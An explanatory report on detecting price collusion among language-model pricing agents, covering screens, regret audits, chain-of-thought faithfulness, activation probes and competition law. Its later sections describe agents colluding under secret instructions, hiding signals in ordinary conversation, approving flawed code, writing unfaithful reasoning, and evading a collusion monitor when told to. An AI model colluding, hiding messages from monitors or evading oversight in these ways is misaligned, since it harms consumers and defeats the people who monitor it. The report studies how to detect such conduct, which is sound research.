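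An experimenter can test whether poor optimisation explains high prices by changing the seller's rival. In a two-firm market in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, prices came close to the competitive level when a language-model seller faced a program that always chose its best reply, but rose above that level when the seller faced another language model. This makes poor optimisation a less likely explanation for the higher prices. An authority can't run the same test on a real firm because it can't swap the firm's rivals.

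### Prices that hardly change, or change together

A screen is a simple test that picks out markets for closer investigation. Some screens flag prices that hardly change, on the reasoning that colluding firms avoid changes that a rival might mistake for cheating. Others flag prices that change together. Both kinds need only a record of prices.

Stable prices are a poor guide to collusion among language-model agents. In Lee's experiments, average prices were highest in the markets made up of copies of OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, and those prices never settled. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted agents settled at the competitive price sooner than two patient agents settled at a high one. A screen for stable, similar prices would flag both pairs and miss the gpt-5-nano markets.

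Prices can also change together for innocent reasons. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. An investigator can try to remove the part of each firm's prices that public information explains, then compare what remains.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, measured correlations between bidders using 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in an auction on the Ethereum blockchain. Many pairs that nobody had shown to be conspiring were strongly correlated, partly because one operator may lawfully bid under several names. To flag only 5% of such pairs, a screen would need an alarm threshold at a correlation between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how thoroughly the investigator first removes pairs with the same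 operator. Collecting more data would not lower the threshold, because the correlation does not come from sampling error.

Screens have a longer record with human cartels. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier methods that used bidding patterns to identify cartels with 84% accuracy when every bidder belonged to the cartel, and 61% to 77% when some did not. Investigators can train such methods on cartels exposed in earlier cases, but they have no comparable collection of proven cases for language-model agents.

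*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test for prices set by two firms' Q-learning programs. The test checks whether the prices are consistent with each firm having chosen its program's settings purely in its own interest. Noisy prices fail if they are far above the competitive level or differ too much between the firms. Prices with no noise also fail, because each firm should want its program to experiment a little, but this failure does not by itself indicate collusion. Language-model agents often post one price for long stretches, so many would fail for this reason.

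A screen can be more informative if the investigator also has data on the products. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) relies on the fact that a firm responds differently to a change in a rival's product when the two collude than when they compete. In an example using the standard demand formula, one of two firms improves its quality from 2 to 2.75. If they compete, the other firm cuts its price from 1.47 to 1.34 to try to keep its customers. If they maximise joint profit, it raises its price from 1.92 to 2.38, because most of the customers it loses go to its partner.

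The other firm's price might also rise because its own costs rose at the same time, so the investigator needs cost data too. In simulated markets, this test detected collusion about as well as existing methods or better.

### Changes after a firm adopts pricing software

If software causes high prices, margins should rise after firms adopt it. To test this, an investigator needs prices and costs from before and after adoption, the adoption date, and similar firms that did not adopt. The German petrol study had to infer adoption dates from prices and account for the possibility that stations adopted the software because their markets were already becoming more profitable.

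Margins can also rise without collusion if the software is better than a manager at detecting that customers will pay more. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) cites research on US apartment buildings that associates shared rental-pricing software with higher rents during economic recoveries. Software that coordinated landlords' rents could produce this pattern, but so could software that detected the recovery early.

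The timing of adoption would be easier to estimate in this test with language models, because a new version's release date is public and many sellers may switch to it at about the same time. But identifying those sellers would still be difficult, and if most of the market switched at once, few unaffected sellers would be left for comparison.

### Reactions to a price cut

To test for retaliation, an investigator needs a record of who cut their price first and how rivals responded. To tell whether the cut was profitable, the investigator also needs data on sales and costs.

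A firm that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival. In the standard market with two firms, a firm that cares only about the current period charges 1.66 when its rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when its rival charges 1.47. It follows its rival down because that is its most profitable reply. To show punishment, an investigator would have to find that the firm priced below its most profitable reply, or kept its price low after the rival had raised its own again.

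An unprofitable price cut does not prove that the rival retaliated. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested one-period price changes on learning programs at several stages of training. After 10,000 steps, when prices were still close to the competitive level, about 41% of the changes were unprofitable. The share was 36% after 50,000 steps, when some programs had learned to punish. Near the competitive price, a firm has little to gain from any change, so many changes reduce its profit whatever the rival does.

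Fluctuating demand adds another difficulty, because the profit after a price cut depends partly on chance. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) deals with this by repeating each forced cut in a thousand simulations and averaging the results, but an investigator in a real market sees each cut only once.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose testing the pricing programs directly instead of waiting for price cuts. An authority would obtain a frozen copy of each program and record the price it would charge after every possible combination of recent prices. Each combination leads to exactly one next combination, so the results show where prices go from any starting point.

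When firms compete, most starting points lead straight back to the usual prices, but when they punish undercutting and then forgive it, most routes back pass through the same low-price situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore count the routes that pass through the busiest situation on the way back. In a small game with three prices, where they listed all 101 equilibria, the count was 1 in every competitive equilibrium and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs, the count correlated with the collusion index at 0.67.

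Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff above which an authority should suspect collusion, and they warn that a program may respond arbitrarily in situations it rarely met during training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices in trained programs tend to return by similar routes whatever disturbed them, and doubted that this amounts to deterrence. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method also misses grim trigger, in which the punishment is permanent. The market never goes back to the high price after such a punishment, so most of the map looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria they classify as competitive, 27 contain a hidden high price sustained by the threat of permanent punishment.

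It would be impossible to map how a language-model agent responds to every situation. With fifteen possible prices, four firms and the 20-period history that Lee used, there are about $10^{94}$ combinations of past prices, not counting what the agent might have written in its notes. An authority could only test a sample of them, and would have to repeat each question because the same model may answer it differently each time.

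### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that an auditor can apply to one seller without examining its program or knowing its rivals' strategies. They start from the idea that a competitive seller should charge roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals are charging at the time. The auditor therefore calculates how much more the seller could have earned with other prices while the rivals' prices stayed as they were:

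$$R(c) = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p)) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big]$$

This is the seller's calibrated regret over $T$ periods if each unit costs it $c$. In period $t$ the seller draws its price $p$ from the probabilities $\pi_t$, and $x_t(p)$ is the share of customers who would buy from it at that price. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, for example "charge 1.60 whenever you charged 2.05", and the formula uses the $\sigma$ that would have earned the most.

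Comparing the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned is too lenient a test. In an example by Hartline, Long and Zhang, one seller can recognise buyers who value neither product highly. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more than this mixture, but the seller could have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and keeping the 0.30. Calibrated regret detects this because it checks each price separately. A hotel that charges more during the week would still pass if its weekday and weekend prices were each good choices.

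Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the weaker comparison fails even when neither seller has special information. One seller can steer a rival's learning program towards high prices while both appear to earn as much as they would have with any single price. They add that an audit of calibrated regret would catch a seller using the fixed price distribution that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, but the rival's learning program would pass.

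The audit has four steps:

1. In every period, the seller records its price probabilities, the price it drew and how much it sold.
2. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at other prices.
3. The auditor calculates calibrated regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than $2r$, where $r$ is the regret that the auditor is willing to tolerate.

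With enough data, the auditor can choose the error rate in advance. If it is 5%, a seller whose true regret is at most $r$ passes, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails, each with a probability of at least 95%.

### Why the seller has to randomise

The second step is difficult because the records show only what the seller sold at the price it charged. To find out how much the seller would have sold at 1.60, the auditor needs it to charge that price sometimes. Suppose the seller does so at random in 2% of periods and sells to 59% of customers each time. The auditor divides 0.59 by 0.02 and enters 29.5 for those periods and zero for all the others. The average over all periods is 0.59, the correct share of customers. The method works even if demand keeps changing, because chance, rather than the seller's judgement, determines when it charges 1.60.

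A seller that never varies its price therefore can't pass the 2024 audit, even if it competes. Hartline, Long and Zhang prove that a good pricing program can meet the requirement by posting a random price in a small share of periods, while losing little profit. But every allowed price must have some chance of being posted, and a shop may have good reasons never to charge some of them.

The 2025 refinement removes this requirement by having the auditor assume the highest possible sales at each price the seller never tried. Since raising a price can't attract more customers, this maximum is the sales at the nearest lower price that the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

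A firm can sometimes show that a higher price would have been a worse choice without ever trying it. For example, a firm in the competitive four-firm market that sometimes tries 2.00 sells to 2.2% of customers at that price. At 3.00 it could not have sold to more than 2.2%, so it would have earned at most 0.044, well below the 0.0815 it earns at the competitive price.

Both versions need a great deal of data. To guarantee the error rates, the number of periods must be at least

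$$T \;\ge\; 2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\alpha$ the error rate and $\pi_{\min}$ the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price it uses. With fifteen prices up to 3.00, a minimum probability of 1%, a tolerance of 0.05 and an error rate of 5%, this comes to 150 billion periods.

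The pass rule contains the same margin of error, so the seller can't dismiss this number as a cautious theoretical bound. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need about 38 billion periods to pass, or 1,200 years at one price per second. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales. Most shops would need a version with a much smaller margin of error.

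### Auditing the four-firm market

An auditor who knows demand and cost exactly can calculate regret without a margin of error. The table gives the exact regret for the standard market with four firms that all charge the same price in every period. The last column matters only when the auditor does not know the cost.

| Price of all four firms | Profit per firm | Best price if the other three stay put | Profit at that price | Regret per period | Cost that would justify the posted price |
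|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.0815 | 1.33 | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.70 | 0.163 | 1.45 | 0.203 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.201 | 1.60 | 0.353 | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| 2.37 | 0.163 | 1.71 | 0.465 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | 1.79 | 0.543 | 0.51 | 2.75 |

Regret is zero at the competitive price. At the monopoly price it is 0.15, the amount each firm could have gained per period by switching to 1.60. It is highest at 3.00, where a few of Lee's markets got stuck, although firms there earn less than half of the competitive profit. Firms at 1.70 and 2.37 have the same collusion index, but regret is more than seven times as high at 2.37.

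A failed audit is therefore evidence of uncompetitive conduct, but not of its cause. Four firms that stay at a price of 2.05 because they fear a price war would fail, and so would four that reached 3.00 by mistake. The high price may be the first group's best choice in the long run, but the auditor still counts the forgone profit as regret because the calculation leaves out how rivals would have reacted. Hartline and colleagues leave out these reactions on purpose, since they regard high prices that depend on them as collusive. They also accept that a seller that merely optimises badly will fail, because firms that want to make money can easily get a better program.

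The audit can also single out the wrong firm. In the market where a patient agent charged 1.65 and a short-sighted one 1.60, the patient agent's regret was about 0.014 per period and the short-sighted agent's was below 0.003. With a tolerance of 0.005 and no margin of error, the patient agent would fail and the short-sighted one would pass, even though it earned more from the high prices. The authority could still lower prices by making the patient agent compete.

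### When the auditor does not know the cost

A high price looks competitive if the auditor believes that the seller's costs are high. According to the last column of the table, a price of 1.70 would be the best choice for a seller whose cost was 1.37. An auditor who knew only that the cost was between 1.00 and 1.40 would therefore find no regret at 1.70, even though the collusion index there is 0.68. The auditor would miss firms charging the monopoly price only if a cost of around 1.74 seemed plausible when the true cost was 1.00.

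Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same weakness in a simulation with two Q-learning programs. The sellers' costs were 0.10 and 0.20. The programs mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, the estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, it was about 0.003, which is below the threshold. An auditor who considered 0.30 possible would therefore have passed the seller, even though nobody had given the program a false cost. An authority could narrow the range of possible costs by studying costs in the industry, or by requiring software vendors to log the costs that sellers enter.

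Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one firm's prices alone cannot detect coordination that exists only in how several firms' prices depend on each other. Knowing the cost would not remove this limitation.

### Which methods researchers have tried on language models

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for collusion by comparing prices or profits with a benchmark, as in nearly all the experiments described so far. The experimenters know the true benchmark, so their results don't show how often an authority that has to estimate costs and demand would be wrong. Fish and colleagues also used regression to measure how agents reacted to rivals' prices, but did not turn the result into a test with an error rate.

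Xu and colleagues looked for parallel bidding by sixty agents, built from twenty models with three prompts each. After they removed everything the public order data could explain, the average correlation between two agents' bids was 0.053 if they used the same model and 0.0001 if they used different models. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but 0.053 is far below the threshold of at least 0.50 that a screen would need in the Ethereum auction.

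Hartline and colleagues demonstrated their audit on Q-learning programs, and they proved guarantees on its error rates that apply to any seller with enough suitable data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn also tested their maps on Q-learning programs. Neither result shows how often these methods would wrongly flag a competitive language-model agent in practice.

The agents of Keppo and colleagues would be a good first test of the regret audit, because their prompts and prices are known. According to the demand formula, the two short-sighted agents at 1.47 had no regret, while the two patient agents at 1.80 could each have earned about 0.037 more per period by undercutting. An auditor with full knowledge of the market could easily tell these pairs apart. But the runs lasted fewer than 200 periods on average, and the agents posted single prices without recording probabilities. The cheaper agents that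 Bichler and colleagues tested would be easier to audit, because they already return a probability for each price and let the software draw the price.

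## Detecting collusion from agents' reasoning and internal activations

A failed regret audit shows that a seller passed up profit, but not whether it did so to avoid a price war or by mistake. The text a language-model agent writes before setting a price may contain evidence of the reason. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

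An agent's written reasoning and its internal activations are both hard to interpret as evidence of collusion. The reasoning may leave out what determined the price, and an investigator can interpret the activations only after matching them with examples of known behaviour.

### Comparing what agents write with what they do

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what drove the model's answer, but chains of thought are often unfaithful. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used a planted hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. By planting notes, Fish and colleagues showed that text can influence a price, but they did not show that an agent's text gives its full reasons.

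Lee and Park tested three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran all nine in the standard market with two firms, and eight of them with three firms as well. Every firm in a market used the same model for 300 periods. Each agent saw the most recent prices and its own cumulative profit, and reasoned step by step before choosing a price.

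For each two-firm run, Lee and Park drew two causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second.

- For the stated graph, another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affects another, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's sales. A claim that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 periods became an arrow.
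- For the behavioural graph, statistical tests looked for the same kinds of influence in the numbers. The rival's price gets an arrow to the agent's price if its past values improve predictions of the agent's price beyond what the agent's own past prices can predict.

Structural faithfulness measures how well the two graphs match. Lee and Park compared them on four variables, namely the agent's price, its rival's price, and the agent's sales and profit. These form six possible pairs. If $J$ is the share of pairs linked in either graph that are linked in both, and $\varphi$ is the share of those common links that point the same way, the score is

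$$C = \frac{3J + 2\varphi + 1}{6}$$

Identical graphs score 1. (Graphs with nothing in common score 0.17. Lee and Park describe a rescaling that would turn this into 0, but most of their published scores fit the formula without it.)

Intent faithfulness measures how well the attitude to a rival in an agent's reasoning matches its pricing. Lee and Park use keywords to label the reasoning in each period competitive, cooperative or neutral. They label the agent's behaviour competitive if it priced below its rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if the two were about equal. The intent gap is 0 if each label is as common in the reasoning as in the behaviour, and 1 if the two have no labels in common.

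| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Structural faithfulness, two firms | Intent gap, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Other open models | −0.69 to −2.90 | −0.55 to −1.57 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

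The table converts Lee and Park's average two-firm indices to the correct scale, so they differ from the published ones. Lee and Park put the competitive profit at 0.183 and the monopoly profit at 0.316, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. Some periods have an index of 1.16 on their scale, which would put joint profit above the monopoly level, and that is impossible. Their three-firm benchmarks are about right.

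Claude Sonnet colluded the most and had the second-lowest structural score of the nine models, but its stated intent matched its behaviour well. GPT-5 had the highest structural score and still earned more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion on its own.

### Would a reader have noticed?

Faithfulness and collusion are different properties, so it is not surprising that they did not coincide. An agent that writes "undercutting would start a price war, so I will stay at 1.90" and then charges 1.90 is both faithful and collusive, and anyone who reads its reasoning can see the evidence of collusion.

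Lee and Park did not test whether monitoring fails, which would require giving a monitor reasoning from both high-priced and competitive markets and counting its correct and false alarms. They acknowledge that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from the reasoning alone. They found no cooperative language in the open models' reasoning, and in the two-firm markets none of those models earned more than the competitive profit on average. A simple search for cooperative language might therefore have worked quite well in the two-firm markets.

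The structural scores are also hard to interpret. In a three-firm run that Lee and Park present as representative, the Claude Sonnet agents all wrote about each other's prices, but the statistical test detected only one of six possible links between those prices. Lee and Park take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But their price chart for Claude Sonnet shows prices settling near the monopoly level within 20 periods, and the test can detect almost nothing when prices hardly move. An agent would therefore get a low score even if it truthfully wrote that it was keeping its price because its rivals were keeping theirs.

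High scores, however, are easy to reach. Two graphs that each contain five of the six possible pairs, chosen at random, overlap by 0.72 on average, the same as Claude Sonnet's overlap. When Lee and Park counted only claims that appeared in at least 30% of periods, GPT-5's overlap fell from 0.92 to 0.59 and Claude Haiku's from 0.88 to 0.41. The demand formula also links prices, sales and profit regardless of the agent's reasoning, so an agent can score well by describing the market correctly without revealing how it chose its price.

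The intent measure fails to distinguish two agents that both charge the monopoly price from two that both charge the competitive price, because it counts both pairs as neutral. It also compares totals over a whole run, so the gap could be zero even if the text and the behaviour disagreed in most periods.

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between structural faithfulness and collusion was −0.30. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

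Reading agents' reasoning would still probably not be enough to detect collusion. An agent may honestly write "2.00 has worked well, so I will keep it." If its rivals reason the same way, the market price stays high without any agent writing anything suspicious. In Lee's separate four-firm experiments, Claude's notes rarely mentioned price wars and DeepSeek's often did, so a monitor that searched for fear of price wars would have flagged DeepSeek, the less collusive model.

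Lee and Park suggest also asking agents hypothetical questions. An investigator could show an agent an invented price cut by its rival and check whether the agent's response fits its earlier reasoning. This could reveal a readiness to retaliate that never shows up in a settled market, where nobody makes a large cut. But an agent that recognises the question as a test might answer differently.

### How a probe works

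A monitor can read an agent's activations instead of relying on what the agent writes. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers.

To train one, researchers collect activations from agents they have labelled as colluding or honest. They usually record them at the end of an agent's message, from layers in the middle of the model. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. If $z$ is the list of activations, after each number has been put on a common scale, and $d$ is the list of weights, the agent's score is

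$$s = z \cdot d$$

A higher score means that the activations look more like those of the colluding agents in the training data.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose three colluding agents score 2, 3 and 5, and three honest ones score 0, 1 and 4. The colluding agent scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

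A probe can have a high AUROC and still be unusable as an alarm, so the share of colluders it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate also matters.

### NARCBench

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a three-part benchmark for testing whether probes can detect colluding groups.

**Core** consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields. In one, four agents decide which of two patients should receive a liver. The hospital's largest benefactor wants the patient with the weaker medical case to get it, and two of the agents have secret instructions to argue for that patient on medical grounds. These two first agree on a plan in a private channel. Then all four discuss the case in public for three rounds and vote. In a control run of each scenario, all four agents are honest. Rose and colleagues discarded runs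 in which the instructed agents did not collude, and trained the probes on the remaining 36.

**Transfer** has six kinds of task. In one, a programmer submits code with a hidden security flaw, and a complicit reviewer comments only on its style. In another, two stock analysts secretly promote the same company.

In **Stego**, a blackjack game, one player counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and a partner uses it to decide how much to bet. Claude models that read the conversations could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of such signals. Given examples from Core instead, which was also the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

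Since the monitor does not know which agents are colluding, it has to combine their scores into one score for the group. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of doing this:

- take the highest score in the group;
- subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest;
- train a classifier on the average, the spread and similar features of the scores;
- line up all the agents' activations in order of their scores and train a classifier on the whole set;
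- measure how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

They trained a separate probe for each of four open models on Core alone and applied each one unchanged to the other two parts. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
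| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

On Core, the best method reached 1.00 for every model. But no method was best in every case. Comparing the agents' activations was best for GPT-OSS-20B on both new parts and worst for Qwen3-32B on Transfer. An operator would have to choose a method before knowing which would work.

The results are weaker at a strict alarm threshold. On Transfer, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and this number is very uncertain because Transfer has at most 36 honest runs per model. The best AUROC on Transfer also fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the group grew from four Qwen3 agents to eight, still with two colluders.

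In all of these tests, the colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the Core probes on uninstructed collusion, in an environment by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault in the system prevented them from sending enough text for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving work anyway. The classifier trained on all the activations reached an AUROC of 0.73, and the similarity measure reached 0.64. The three methods that use only the agents' scores performed at chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

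Some of the approvals may not have been collusion. Another language model found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have judged the work badly. If so, wrong labels partly explain the low scores. The test doesn't establish how well the probes detect collusion that nobody asked for, but it gives little reason to expect near-perfect results like those from Core.

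### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In NARCBench, every colluding agent had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent decided to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this possibility with 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

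The agents in the key control group received the same collusion instruction and private-channel invitation as the colluders, plus a short note saying they had decided not to take part. They then refused in the private channel. If a probe detects the decision to collude, these refusers should score like honest agents.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe in the same way as Rose and colleagues, but it did no better than guessing at separating agents that colluded from agents that refused to (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of ordinary honest agents.

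To guard against this kind of error, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and gave all four agents the same final prompt. They also checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. But the model had still processed the colluders' instruction before the researchers recorded its activations. The check on honest agents could not reveal this problem, because neither group had received the instruction.

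Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it could have done so by detecting the note about refusing. To test this, they deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages, and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

To look for the decision itself, they gave another group of agents the instruction and told them the choice was theirs. 1,802 joined and 560 refused. All of them had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate clear cases of joining from refusals could not rely on the instruction. The table compares this decision probe with the one trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

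| Test | Probe trained on instructed agents | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with instruction and private messages deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, joined against refused after the same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

So the activations contain some information about the decision. Deleting the instruction also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may account for part of the fall to 0.61, but the decision probe kept more of its accuracy after the same deletion. The decision probe is still a weak monitor. The 45% in the last row comes from its best version, which Mohsin and Rahman trained with extra honest examples, and more than half of all attempts got past it. Training on more agents that had joined did not help.

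They found two other reasons why published results can look too good. One is that monitors often score a discussion after the vote. A rule that flags any group in which somebody voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 without using activations, but it could detect nothing before the vote. In Transfer and Stego, Rose and colleagues recorded activations after each agent's final response, which in some tasks included a vote.

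The probe's large lead over monitors that read text came mostly from its indirect access to the secret instruction, which the public discussion did not contain. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used what every agent had argued for in every public round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

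### From secret instructions to a high price

A typical pricing agent has no secret instruction to collude, no partner and no private channel. Every seller in the market may also share the goal of earning as much as possible, so the signal that made most of the probes accurate is missing.

Mohsin and Rahman came closer to this situation by training the goal into a model's weights. They trained the model on replies from agents that had colluded, with the instruction to collude removed. In a pilot, agents running on the trained model voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, although no prompt mentioned collusion. The two probes distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93.

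This result is encouraging because a tendency to keep prices high would also come from a model's weights. But the alarm thresholds no longer worked. The probe trained on instructed agents caught every colluding group but also flagged 21% of the groups that used the honestly trained version. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The probes may also have detected traces of the colluders' writing style rather than a goal. In addition, the colluders learned by copying a few scenarios of committee sabotage, whereas a commercial model acquires its pricing habits from general training.

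Mohsin and Rahman's probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on published examples of agents colluding without instructions, again from Shi, Zhang and Yang. A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly. In the rounds that Rose and colleagues studied, however, the text had revealed almost nothing. Whether a probe or a text-based monitor works better may therefore depend on the case, and neither has been reliable on its own.

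A probe trained on deception could also miss tacit price collusion simply because the agent isn't concealing anything. An agent that keeps its price at 1.92 because its rival does so may treat this as ordinary good business, whereas an agent that argues for a patient on medical grounds while hiding a donor's request is deceiving the committee.

Neither research group tested probes on pricing agents, and anyone who did would have to decide what to label as collusion. Labelling every high price as collusion would repeat the mistake of scoring after the vote. The probe might learn to detect when the model is about to post a high price, which anyone can observe once the price is posted. To be useful, it would have to distinguish different reasons for the same price, such as fear of retaliation and a mistaken belief that few customers would switch.

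Researchers could create such examples by telling one agent that its rival matches every price cut and another that customers rarely switch sellers. But the probe might then learn only to recognise those two sentences. A better design, modelled on the free choices in Mohsin and Rahman, would give many copies of an agent the same prompt and price history. Researchers could then take the copies that keep the price high and use hypothetical price cuts to sort them by how they expect their rival to react.

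### Access to rival firms' agents

Rose and colleagues assume that the monitor can see the activations of every agent. They give four settings where this is realistic:

- a company that runs all the agents in its own product;
- safety tests before a model's release;
- firms that run open models on their own computers;
- providers that monitor their own closed models.

Collusion between rival sellers' agents is usually hard to detect from their internal activations. If one shop runs an open model and the other uses a commercial service, nobody can inspect both agents' activations. Each shop could probe its own agent or ask its provider to do so, but shops have little reason to look for behaviour that raises their profits.

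A provider that serves both shops could examine both agents, and shared habits are also most likely to lead to high prices in this case. The provider would still have to know that the two customers compete, and it would be inspecting their confidential pricing. If the agents run on different models, some of the methods in NARCBench would not work even with full access, because the models' activations are not directly comparable. Each model would need its own probe, and measuring the similarity between the agents' activations would be meaningless.

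Other methods would fail when every agent colludes, because they look for a contrast within the group. Suppose that honest agents score 0 and colluding ones score 3. If two of four agents collude, the average of the two highest scores exceeds the average of the two lowest by 3. If all four collude, the difference is zero, as it is when all four are honest. In most of the pricing experiments described earlier, no honest seller was left for comparison when prices were high. A monitor could still detect the collusion from the highest score, which it can calculate from separate reports without pooling activations.

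An authority could ask each firm to run an approved probe on its agents and report only the score. The scores would need careful calibration. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee discussions and code reviews, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Firms could also try to lower their agents' scores. In another test, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 55% when agents were told about the monitor and colluders were told to evade it, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody has tested these probes on agents trained to evade them.

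Saved text would be easier to collect than activations. Mohsin and Rahman did not publish their activations, which take up about 120 gigabytes, because others can recompute them by running the saved conversations through the same open model. An authority could do the same with a pricing agent, without access to the firm's live system, if the firm had kept the agent's prompts, price history, notes and reasoning, along with the exact version of the model. For a closed model, the authority would need the provider's help to obtain activations. To compare all the sellers in a market, it would need these records from each seller.

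## What competition law needs to have proved

A US court would probably not find unlawful collusion even if a complete set of records showed that two agents kept prices high because each expected the other to retaliate against a cut. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts require proof of some form of agreement. EU and UK law also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. A firm that only watches its rivals and adapts its own prices generally breaks neither rule.

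US judges may infer an agreement from circumstances, because conspirators seldom leave a signed contract. Under the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a federal appeals ruling about casino hotels, plaintiffs need parallel conduct, such as prices that rise together, and "plus factors" that make an agreement more likely. The usual ones are a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

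### Agents that only watch prices

A motive to collude, or conduct that seems to go against a seller's own interest, is weak evidence of an agreement when a market has few sellers. Every seller would like high prices, and one that declines to undercut may expect its rivals to notice and match the cut. The Third Circuit accepts that such firms can keep prices above the competitive level without acting together. The market that Fish and colleagues studied fits this description well. Their agents exchanged no messages, so the signs of a traditional conspiracy would be missing too.

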